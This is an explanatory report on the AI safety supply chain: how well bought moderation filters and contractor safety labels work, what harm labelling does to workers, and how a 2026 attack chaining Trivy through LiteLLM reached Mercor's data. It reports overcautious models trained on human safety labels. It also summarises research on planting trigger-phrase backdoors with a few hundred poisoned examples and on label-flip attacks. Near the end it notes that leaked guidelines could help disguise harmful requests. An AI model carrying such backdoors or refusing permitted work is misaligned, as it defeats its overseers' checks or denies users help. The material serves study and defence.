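Suppliers and buyers may also define harm differently. OpenAI's "hate" category covers abuse based on sexual orientation, but Chua and colleagues classed such abuse as an insult because sexuality is not on the list of protected traits they took from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines. Perspective has no category for sexual content or self-harm, which the researchers counted as harmful, so its average of 28 may partly reflect harms that Jigsaw did not build it to detect. The researchers matched each supplier's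 categories to their own, but they admit that the match is imprecise.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem more directly. Experts such as doctors, teachers and lawyers in six African countries wrote questions, which GPT-5 turned into local rules for an AI assistant. Other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and each filter had to find the violations. The table gives F1 scores for three filters, first in English and then in ten African languages.

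| Filter | Whose definition of harm | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Supplier's | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Qwen3Guard | Supplier's | 64 | 30 | 42 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (smaller version) | Buyer's | 97 | 85 | 78 |

Qwen3Guard, the best filter on average in the Singapore test, did poorly when given rules other than its own. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard did much better, although an OpenAI model wrote the rules, which may have suited another OpenAI model. The larger version's score fell from 95 in English to 52 when everything was in African languages, so choosing it would have been a mistake here. Most of the African-language text came from Google Translate, and native speakers reviewed only a sample, so some errors may come from the translation.

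Sabadin and colleagues used a different standard, the accuracy of an individual native speaker. They tested five open systems in eleven languages on harmful texts and harmless lookalikes. In 51 of the 55 combinations, the system fell short of the native speakers. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Two of the three authors work for the company Tuteliq, and the paper does not test the behaviour-based approach it proposes, but its finding about existing filters fits the other results. *TWGuard* (2026) also warns that a filter can support a language and still fail on a regional variety of it.

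### Why most flags can be wrong

A hypothetical platform handles 10 million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, which is better than any service managed in the 2025 audit.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful messages | 900 | 100 |
| 9,999,000 harmless messages | 49,995 | 9,949,005 |

The filter flags 50,895 messages, and fewer than 2% of those flags are right. If the platform blocked every flagged message, it would block about 55 harmless messages for each harmful one.

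Tonneau and colleagues asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets representing a full day on Twitter in September 2022. They tested several classifiers on these tweets, including Perspective and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. None could catch most of the hate speech without also flagging large amounts of harmless content. Many of the false positives were rude tweets that did not attack any protected group.

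The classifiers were still useful for sorting, since about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. A person reading those top-scoring tweets would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random. So a buyer can much more safely use a bought filter to choose what people review first than to remove content automatically. How well this works depends on the human reviewers.

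### Updates that nobody notices

Now suppose the supplier updates its model and the catch rate on the hypothetical platform falls from 90% to 80%, while the false-positive rate stays the same.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 900 | 800 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 200 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 49,995 | 49,995 |
| Total flags | 50,895 | 50,795 |

Misses have doubled, but total flags have fallen by only 0.2%. A daily count of this size varies by a couple of hundred by chance, so nobody watching the number of flags would notice the drop. They would notice if the false-positive rate doubled, because the number of flags would nearly double too.

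Randomly checking unflagged messages would not help much either. Before the update, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 of them to find one that the filter missed.

The platform can detect the problem by testing the filter on a private set of messages it already knows to be harmful. Say it has 500 and runs them through the filter every week. Before the update the filter catches about 450, and afterwards about 400. Since the messages are the same each time, the difference must come from the filter. The margin of error in using 450 out of 500 to estimate the catch rate on similar messages is about 2.6 percentage points, so the 10-point fall is clear. With only 50 messages the margin would be about 8 points, and a fall from 45 to 40 would be hard to interpret.

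The buyer's test set should cover the buyer's languages and rules, and the buyer has to update it as abuse changes. It should also stay private, because a supplier that trained on it could pass the test without improving on other messages. Keeping it private is difficult with a hosted service, because the buyer has to send the test messages to the supplier. Mixing them into ordinary traffic makes them harder to pick out. For child-abuse images, most buyers could not lawfully keep a test set and have to rely on the specialist supplier's own checks.

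Jigsaw retrained its Perspective filter without publishing a log of the changes or letting users stay on an old version. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a well-known toxicity ranking. The newer scores may have been more accurate, but anyone who compared an old result with a new one could have concluded that a model had become safer when only the filter had changed.

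OpenAI is more candid about this, warning in its guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that developers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the service, lists a version dated 26 September 2024 alongside a "latest" version that can change. A developer who chooses the dated version avoids unexpected changes but misses improvements. The guide's code samples use the "latest" version, so many developers have probably chosen it without thinking.

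### When the supplier closes the service

Perspective is due to shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw will not offer direct help with moving to another service. In 2021 Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times had built it into their comment systems.

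Customers who replace Perspective API will need to choose their thresholds again, because a score of 0.7 from another classifier means something different. On *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support page for the forum software Discourse, staff say they have been contacting affected customers, and users discuss switching to general language models. They can switch, but in a test by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate only by flagging a great deal of harmless content.

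The shutdown of Perspective is a worse problem for researchers, because nobody will be able to reproduce its scores. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and they have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that some comparison remains possible. They also warn that OpenAI's endpoint could create the same dependence, since it too is free and one company controls it. A downloaded model is safer in this respect because it keeps working even if its maker stops supporting it.

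### Would a second filter help?

A buyer might add a second filter and act whenever either one flags a message. If each filter misses 10% of harmful messages, and a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. In practice, a message that is hard for one filter is often hard for another, so the pair is likely to miss more than 1%.

If each filter misses a share *p* of harmful messages and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). The correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 when the filters miss exactly the same messages. With *p* at 10%:

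| Correlation | Share missed by both | Misses per 1,000 harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.24 | 3.2% | 32 |
| 0.38 | 4.4% | 44 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

The two middle values are realistic. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured errors among language models that judge other models' answers. Errors from different models had an average correlation of 0.24. For two judges trained from the same base model and differing only in their random starting point, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.39. Judging answers is a different job from screening messages, so the figures for filters could be higher or lower.

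Different filters can make the same mistakes because they were trained on related data. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on data that Jigsaw published, and other researchers trained classifiers on Perspective's own scores. A buyer who paired one of these with Perspective would get much the same result from both. Buying from two companies does not guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and check software, notes that suppliers often train on overlapping public data and start from the same base models. It recommends measuring the correlation and measuring it again after every update.

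The private test set can also measure how often two filters miss the same messages. If each filter misses 50 of the 500 messages, independent filters would both miss about five. If both miss 16, the correlation is about 0.24, and the second filter still helps, but much less than it would if the misses were independent.

The second filter also adds false positives. If each filter on the invented platform wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and these errors are independent, the daily number of false flags rises from 49,995 to about 99,700. In return, the two filters together would catch at most 90 more harmful messages a day than one alone.

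## How good are safety labels and reviews made by contractors?

The safety labels and reviews that labs buy from contractors vary greatly in quality. A lab can catch careless workers fairly easily, but careful workers who understand the rules differently and workers who sabotage the data are much harder to deal with.

### From a written rule to a label

Suppose a lab decides that its model should refuse to describe methods of self-harm, and should do so kindly. The rule passes through several hands before it affects the model:

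1. The lab's staff turn the rule into a guideline with definitions, examples and a scoring scale.
2. The supplier loads the guideline and a batch of conversations into its labelling platform and assigns contractors.
3. A contractor reads a user's request and one or more answers, then scores them or picks the best.
4. The supplier checks some of the labels, for instance by asking a second person or by slipping in items whose correct label it already knows.
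5. The lab adds the accepted labels to a training set or a test set.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the two policies OpenAI starts with. One defines which requests are unsafe, and the other sets out how the model should respond to each kind. Some requests get a brief apology and a refusal. A request for self-harm methods gets a refusal that acknowledges the user's distress, and a request to classify a harmful text may get a full answer. In a simplified scoring rule for brief refusals, a short apology with a refusal scores 7 points, each fault, such as a judgemental tone, takes off one point, and any forbidden content reduces the score to 1.

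The lab then trains the model on these labels, often with a method called direct preference optimisation. Each training example is a request with a chosen answer and a rejected one. For each answer, the software divides the probability that the model writes it by the probability that a reference copy of the model does, then takes the logarithm. Let *m* be that number for the chosen answer minus the number for the rejected one. Training minimises −log *σ*(*βm*), where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and *β* is a constant that the lab sets. This quantity falls as *m* rises, so training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The formula doesn't test whether the chosen answer is safe, so if a contractor clicks the wrong one, training pushes the model towards it.

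### What happens when someone misreads the rule

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a 2022 OpenAI paper, shows how much a guideline can leave to the contractor's judgment. When two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, contractors had to decide which was more likely to harm the user, so they had to imagine who the user was. By contrast, the industry group MLCommons requires annotators to assume that the user lives in North America or Western Europe, according to the guideline it published in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024).

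Annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some of them preferred answers about self-harm that gave an American suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users in other countries. Mu and colleagues also found that human safety labels could make a model too cautious. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, a model trained on human safety feedback scored 91.7, while a model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8. Their own method, in which an AI model grades answers against detailed written rules, scored 97.1. OpenAI was testing its own method against its own policy, so the exact gap may not carry over to other labs.

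The lab can also misunderstand its own labels. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examined two widely used public datasets in which each pair has a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. In PKU-SafeRLHF, "chosen" means only the safer of the two, and 82.2% of the chosen answers were unsafe. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, "rejected" often meant less helpful, and 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. A lab that assumed "chosen" meant safe and "rejected" meant unsafe would reward harmful answers with the first dataset and often punish safe ones with the second, although the annotators may have followed their guidelines exactly. The percentages are approximate because a small AI model classified the answers, but its error rate would have to be very high for the problem to disappear.

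### Disagreement among careful people

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons annotators may disagree about safety: misunderstanding the task, ambiguity in the rule, and different values. The researchers took 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated and trained a simple model to imitate each person's ratings, to see which features of a conversation led that person to call it unsafe.

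Some annotators misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the guideline asked only about the model's reply. If a lab trained on those labels, it could teach a model that a good refusal is unsafe. Other annotators objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing outright. The experts' reference labels count such replies as safe, but the annotators had a point, since the rule doesn't make this clear.

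Values also differed between groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the model replied kindly before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to find the reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Labs often settle such cases by majority vote, which hides the disagreement and doesn't show which of the three causes was behind it. Better training would help with a misunderstanding, but it would make little sense as a response to a difference in values.

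Hiring experts does not necessarily help. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers about mental health. After spending 90 minutes together going through the scales and practising, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

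The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The correlations for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on ADHD, the opposite of what a lab would want.

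The psychiatrists agreed least on whether the answer made the limits of an AI clear. One gave 92% of the answers a 2 because they included no explicit reminder that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The first gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that the second gave a 4, and the average of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

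Three psychiatrists are a tiny sample, and the correlation may be low partly because many of the answers were similarly good. The paper is also inconsistent about its harm scales, describing 5 as the best score on every factor but later treating high harm scores as more harm. Still, the disagreement about limits is too lopsided to be chance. If a lab bought labels from only one of these psychiatrists, its model would differ noticeably depending on which one it hired.

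### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Unlike the psychiatrists, many contractors at Scale AI, a large labelling supplier in which Meta later bought a 49% stake, apparently weren't trying to do the work well. The magazine Inc obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale programme that was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI. Landymore summarises Inc's findings from March 2023 to April 2024 in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

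The documents describe contributors who wrote gibberish, false information and explanations generated by ChatGPT. A former manager of the work queue told Inc that Scale did not verify the degrees clients required, and that there were no background checks. Another team once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's group. Former contractors said that many spammers were paid anyway, and that some who were caught came back by disguising their location. Supervisors were advised to screen entries with ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect AI-written text. Some memos called for rejecting or removing all contributors from certain countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which would have excluded honest workers too.

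Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had clear safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The claim about safeguards could be true even if the rest of the story is right, since Scale could have paid for spam and then discarded it. The documents are good evidence that Scale had a serious spam problem, but they do not establish how much of the spam ended up in Google's models. Google would have had to check the deliveries itself to find out.

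### Workers who ask a chatbot

Paid online workers were using AI models to do their tasks within months of ChatGPT's release. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers used AI for a summarising task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut its use by about half.

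*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) has the most detailed recent figures on suspected AI use. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin paid 250 people to fill in a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded their keystrokes. They suspected AI use if someone copied the survey's text and pasted in outside text, pasted something into every open question, or admitted using AI. When copying and pasting were disabled, they had to rely on other signs.

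| Platform and version of the survey | People | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | None |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes, copy and paste disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

Workers on both platforms earned the equivalent of $15 an hour and had approval rates above 98%, so neither pay nor approval ratings explain the difference between the platforms. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but 29.4% of the responses were then poor in other ways, such as answering an open question with "yes". The researchers could not confirm who had used AI.

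A survey about drones also differs from safety labelling, and labs often buy from suppliers that manage their own workforce. Labelling could be easier to fake, though, because a contractor who shows two answers to a chatbot and clicks on the one it picks leaves no AI-written text behind. The lab then pays for human judgement but gets an unknown model's label. This matters more because AI models disagree about safety. When Oesterling and colleagues had five of them label answers about drugs and weapons, every pair gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the items.

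Buyers often fail to notice AI-written answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers said they had seen AI-written ones. About 14% of those who noticed kept the answers in their data without special treatment. No detection tool is universally reliable, according to the paper, so Scale's use of ZeroGPT probably let some spam through and may have cast suspicion on honest workers.

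### Catching guessers with hidden check tasks

A supplier can mix in items whose correct label it already knows and count each worker's mistakes on them. Suppose the task is to mark answers as safe or unsafe, and an honest worker gets 5% of the items wrong. A lazy worker who guesses on 30% of the items and labels the rest honestly will get half the guesses wrong, for an error rate of 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50%, or 18.5%.

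A check could give each worker 20 check items and flag anyone who makes more than two errors. For a worker with error rate *p*, the chance of exactly *k* errors on *n* items is C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of *n*. An honest worker makes no errors 35.8% of the time, one error 37.7% and two 18.9%, a total of about 92.5%, so the check wrongly flags 7.5% of honest workers. For a guesser, those probabilities are 1.7%, 7.6% and 16.4%, so the check flags about 74% of guessers.

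More items improve both results:

| Check items | Errors allowed | Guessers flagged | Honest workers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 74% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 5 | 92% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 98.5% | 1.1% |

The honest column matters because even a low rate of false flags can affect many workers. If 100 out of 1,000 workers are guessers, the 20-item check flags 74 of them along with 68 honest workers. A supplier that fired everyone flagged would lose almost as many good workers as bad ones. With 100 items, the check would flag about 98 guessers and 10 honest workers.

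The supplier must either spend more labour on these checks each week or wait longer for the full results. If a contractor labels 1,000 items a week, 100 checks take up a tenth of the week's work. Spreading them over five weeks reduces that to 2%, but a contractor who guesses can then submit five weeks of bad labels before all 100 results are in. A sensible supplier would look at the first 20 results, give more checks to workers whose results look doubtful, and hold back their labels in the meantime.

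Check items need an undisputed answer, so they measure attention better than judgement. If the supplier had used the second psychiatrist's scores as the answer key, the first would have failed. A worker who gives every item to a good chatbot might pass the checks. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67.4% of suspected AI users answered a simple reading question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. The researchers suspect that these users had a chatbot write their written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves, so check items may still identify some of them.

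### How few bad examples can change a model

If one worker in ten guesses as in the example, the overall error rate rises only from 5% to 6.35%. Random mistakes like these partly cancel out, but deliberate ones may not, and a saboteur would take care to answer the check items correctly.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger phrase. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed the trigger, into the ordinary training text. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when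 there were 250 poisoned documents, but not when there were 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Contractors are more likely to contribute to fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of chosen examples. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned two existing models to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The models behaved normally without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would probably have missed the problem.

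This means that a large dataset gives a lab little protection against one bad contractor. But nobody in this experiment infiltrated a supplier, and the researchers note that there has been little study of the contractor route. They tested simple behaviours in models that are small by current standards. More training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors. They did not test whether backdoors from early training would survive a lab's full safety training.

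A contractor who only picks between answers has less freedom than one who writes them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false preferences may need many of them. It also cites a newer attack that needs only a few reversed labels if the attacker chooses the pairs strategically. A contractor who sees only the pairs the platform hands out would struggle to choose them that way.

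Enough honest mistakes can also do damage. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-4o on data that was 10% incorrect sharply reduced its performance and safety. This is related to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more emergent misalignment than obviously wrong advice. If that holds for contractors' work, plausible mistakes are more dangerous than Scale's gibberish, as well as harder to spot.

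But 10% is not a general limit. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and stopping training earlier usually avoided it. In one of OpenAI's experiments, 200 good examples were enough to reverse the misalignment completely. Careless labelling will more often make a model mediocre than misaligned, and a lab that tests the model during training has a good chance of noticing the problem.

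### The people who review harmful content

Training moderation filters also requires people to label harmful text. OpenAI's best-known project of this kind was with Sama, an outsourcing firm in Kenya. Perrigo (2023) revealed it in the TIME magazine article *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. According to MobileSyrup's summary, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of pieces of text starting in November 2021, some of them graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Their labels helped build a toxic-content detector that became part of ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed the work and called it a "necessary step" in reducing violent material.

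One worker told Perrigo of recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse, and called the experience torture. Sama later began a trial for OpenAI labelling images, some of which were illegal under American law, and soon cancelled all its work for the company. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reports that Sama cited concern about the content, while employees heard that the real reason was bad publicity over Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

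Since then, some labelling work has moved to specialists like those Mercor recruits, and AI models do more of the grading. Mu and colleagues needed only 518 hand-labelled answers to tune their AI grader, and they labelled those themselves. But Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes Kenyans as still being the underpaid labour behind AI training and moderation, and reports that they have formed the Data Labelers Association to fight for better conditions.

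In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a Meta contract that it said it had tried to keep (Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*). By November it was selling its assets and closing down, citing lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). That same month, Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reported on moderators in Nairobi who say that reviewing material from Facebook and Instagram damaged their mental health. These accounts show that the harm is serious for some workers, but not how common it is.

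Sama presented its jobs as a way out of poverty. Vota (2026) reports in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* that Sama said workers' incomes quadrupled after four years and that it wanted them to move on within two. Moving on may be good for workers, but it means the supplier is always training newcomers on difficult rules. Losing a contract is worse, because everyone who has learned the client's rules may leave at once.

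Bad conditions probably make the work less accurate too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the factors that change people's judgements and warns that annotators' standards drift over time. It recommends regular calibration tasks and audits. An exhausted or distressed moderator may well stop reading closely, and speed targets would make this worse. It is unclear how many errors this causes.

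Even a small increase in errors matters because most flagged messages are harmless. The invented platform flagged 900 harmful messages and 49,995 harmless ones out of 10 million a day. Suppose people review every flag, make errors at the same rate on both kinds of message, and remove whatever they judge harmful.

| Reviewers | Harmful messages removed | Harmless messages removed | Share of removals that are right |
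|---|---|---|---|
| One, wrong 5% of the time | 855 | 2,500 | 25% |
| One, wrong 18.5% of the time | 734 | 9,249 | 7% |
| Two who must agree, each wrong 5% of the time | 812 | 125 | 87% |

A good reviewer working alone would still remove about three harmless messages for every harmful one. A second opinion helps a lot, and is needed only for the 3,355 messages the first reviewer wants to remove. As with a second filter, the real benefit would be smaller if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

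### Contractors who see users' private lives

Reviewers and labellers must read a conversation to judge it. In August 2025, four contractors who worked on Meta's AI told Business Insider that they regularly saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Users also sent selfies and explicit photos. The contractors found the work through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that recruit people to train AI. They said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*).

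Meta replied that it has strict policies on access to personal data, deliberately limits what contractors see, and tells them how to handle any personal information they come across. It added that contractors may see some personal information when they work on personalisation, which means adapting answers to individual users. The two accounts are compatible. It is hard to judge whether an answer suits a particular person without knowing something about them, but a contractor would rarely need that person's phone number.

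Four contractors cannot show how widespread the problem was, and human review of this kind is not new. Apple's contractors were hearing sensitive Siri recordings in 2019. But people tell chatbots things they would not say to a voice assistant, and each conversation passes to a supplier whose security the user cannot judge. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) had reported weeks earlier that Scale, which owns Outlier, left confidential training material from several clients in Google Docs that anyone could open. Software can remove most names and phone numbers before a contractor sees the text, but it is much worse at hiding the identity of someone who has described their job, town and divorce.

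## How do breaches at suppliers reach AI labs?

Attackers who break into a supplier may copy what a lab gave it, such as instructions for labellers, or use the supplier's logins to get into other systems, including the lab's own. The breach can also start several companies away from the lab. In March 2026 attackers tampered with a free security tool and ended up with data from Mercor, a labelling supplier.

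### From a security scanner to Mercor

The security tool was Trivy, which programmers use to scan software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM, the library for connecting applications to AI services, ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests each new version and publishes it. Thieves like build pipelines because they contain the passwords for publishing. Security researchers attribute the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP. It went like this:

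1. In late February, the attackers found a badly configured part of Trivy's own build system and stole an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. Trivy's maker describes what followed in Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The company replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, so the attackers still had a way in.
2. On 19 March, they published a malicious version of Trivy. They also took a companion tool that runs Trivy inside build pipelines and pointed 76 of its 77 version labels at malicious code. Many companies' pipelines fetch the tool by its label, so they ran the attackers' code although nobody there had changed a setting.
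3. LiteLLM's pipeline ran a compromised copy of Trivy. According to Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which also held long-lived publishing credentials. The security scan could therefore read passwords that it never needed.
4. On 24 March, the attackers used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages.
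5. Mercor was using LiteLLM. The malware collected credentials from Mercor's computers, and the attackers used what they had stolen to get in and download data. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, adds that they reportedly entered with a login for Mercor's private network.

The altered Trivy tool stole credentials and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. The attackers disguised each fake change to the companion tool with the author's name, date and description from the genuine change it replaced. One of the two LiteLLM releases ran its malware whenever Python started on the machine, even for a program that didn't use LiteLLM.

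LiteLLM had some warning, because Aqua published guidance for users on 20 March. The last malicious copies of Trivy appeared on 22 March. LiteLLM had about two to five days to replace its publishing credentials before anyone misused them, depending on which copy its pipeline ran.

To anticipate this attack, Anthropic or OpenAI would have had to ask which scanner LiteLLM's developers used. Even Mercor seems to have found the chain confusing, because it called LiteLLM a "code scanning tool" in its letter to the people affected, which is what Trivy is.

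### When it happened, and how many companies it reached

Reports give different dates for the LiteLLM releases. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives 27 March, as does a lawsuit against Mercor that it describes. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, give 24 March at 10:39 UTC. Their date is almost certainly right, because Mercor says the intruder's access to its systems began on 24 March. LiteLLM updated its public notice on 27 March, which may explain the mistake.

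The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. FutureSearch, an outside company, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the problem to PyPI. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00 UTC, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns everyone who installed or upgraded the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC.

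TechInformed puts LiteLLM's downloads at nearly 95 million a month, or about 88,000 every 40 minutes on average. Many of those downloads would have been harmless, because a program that asks for one exact version keeps getting that version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made package of the software and everything it needs) were unaffected for this reason.

The security firm CloudSEK gave a much larger estimate of 2,500 affected organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). That is almost five times as many pipelines as there would have been downloads at the average rate. Companies keep local copies of packages, which could explain part of the gap. But CloudSEK calls the figures reconstructed exposure and says they need independent verification, so they are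 better read as an estimate of how many organisations and pipelines could have been hit. Mercor was the first organisation to confirm publicly that the campaign had breached it, according to Hartman.

### What the thieves took from Mercor

The extortion gang Lapsus$, which researchers believe works with TeamPCP, claimed responsibility for the Mercor theft and began auctioning the data. Nolan reports that the gang said it had as much as four terabytes, and that the samples it published appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports a claim of only "hundreds of gigabytes".

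The Next Web presents the four terabytes as Mercor's finding, but neither of the company's June statements gives a total. The gang's breakdown adds up to about 4.15 terabytes, which is consistent with its claim. The samples suggest that the gang had real data but don't show how much, and sellers of stolen data have an incentive to exaggerate.

Mercor (2026) published its findings on 25 June, after an investigation with Google's security company Mandiant and others, and began writing to the people affected the same day. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data.

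| | Attackers' or plaintiffs' claim | What Mercor has confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Up to 4 terabytes | The intruder downloaded data; no total |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes | Nothing specific |
| User database | 211 gigabytes | Nothing specific |
| Interview videos and identity documents | About 3 terabytes | Nothing specific in public; each letter lists what the thieves took about that person |
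| People affected | More than 40,000 | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
| Clients' information | Lapsus$ published what looked like Slack messages and support tickets | "Very limited" impact |

The two accounts of how many people were affected can both be true, though they sound very different. Mercor could accurately call 40,000 people a very limited subset of five million, since they make up 0.8% of the total, but that is still a lot of people whose Social Security numbers or passports might be for sale. Mercor says that the thieves took nothing about its employees and that it has no evidence of fraud with the data.

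Mercor's reason for the small effect on clients is plausible. Many labs have contractors log in to the lab's own labelling platform, so the prompts and answers never sit on Mercor's computers. But this doesn't cover every client, and people also discuss their work outside the platform. TechInformed notes that Mercor's project tools can include Slack, Airtable and Notion. A project manager who pastes part of a lab's guideline into Slack to settle an argument creates a copy at Mercor, even if every label stays with the lab. The Slack messages in the gang's samples may or may not have contained such material. Mercor says it gave each client findings specific to that client, so the labs probably know much more than the public.

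### Why training methods are worth stealing

The coverage in April focused on the labs' training methods rather than the passports. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, says the breach may have exposed how labs select data, what they tell labellers to do and how they plan their training.

A rival lab could use such material to avoid a lot of trial and error. Anyone can collect pairs of good and bad answers, but a guideline describes what makes one answer better, and later versions show which earlier ideas failed. The list of projects alone would show a competitor what a lab thinks its model is bad at.

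Safety guidelines would also be useful to people who want to misuse a model. Someone with the complete rules could find the kind of request the model answers most fully, such as classifying a harmful text under OpenAI's policy, and disguise a harmful question as one. A thief who found the answer key to a supplier's hidden check items could sell it to workers who want to guess on everything else. Mercor has not said whether the stolen files included anything like this.

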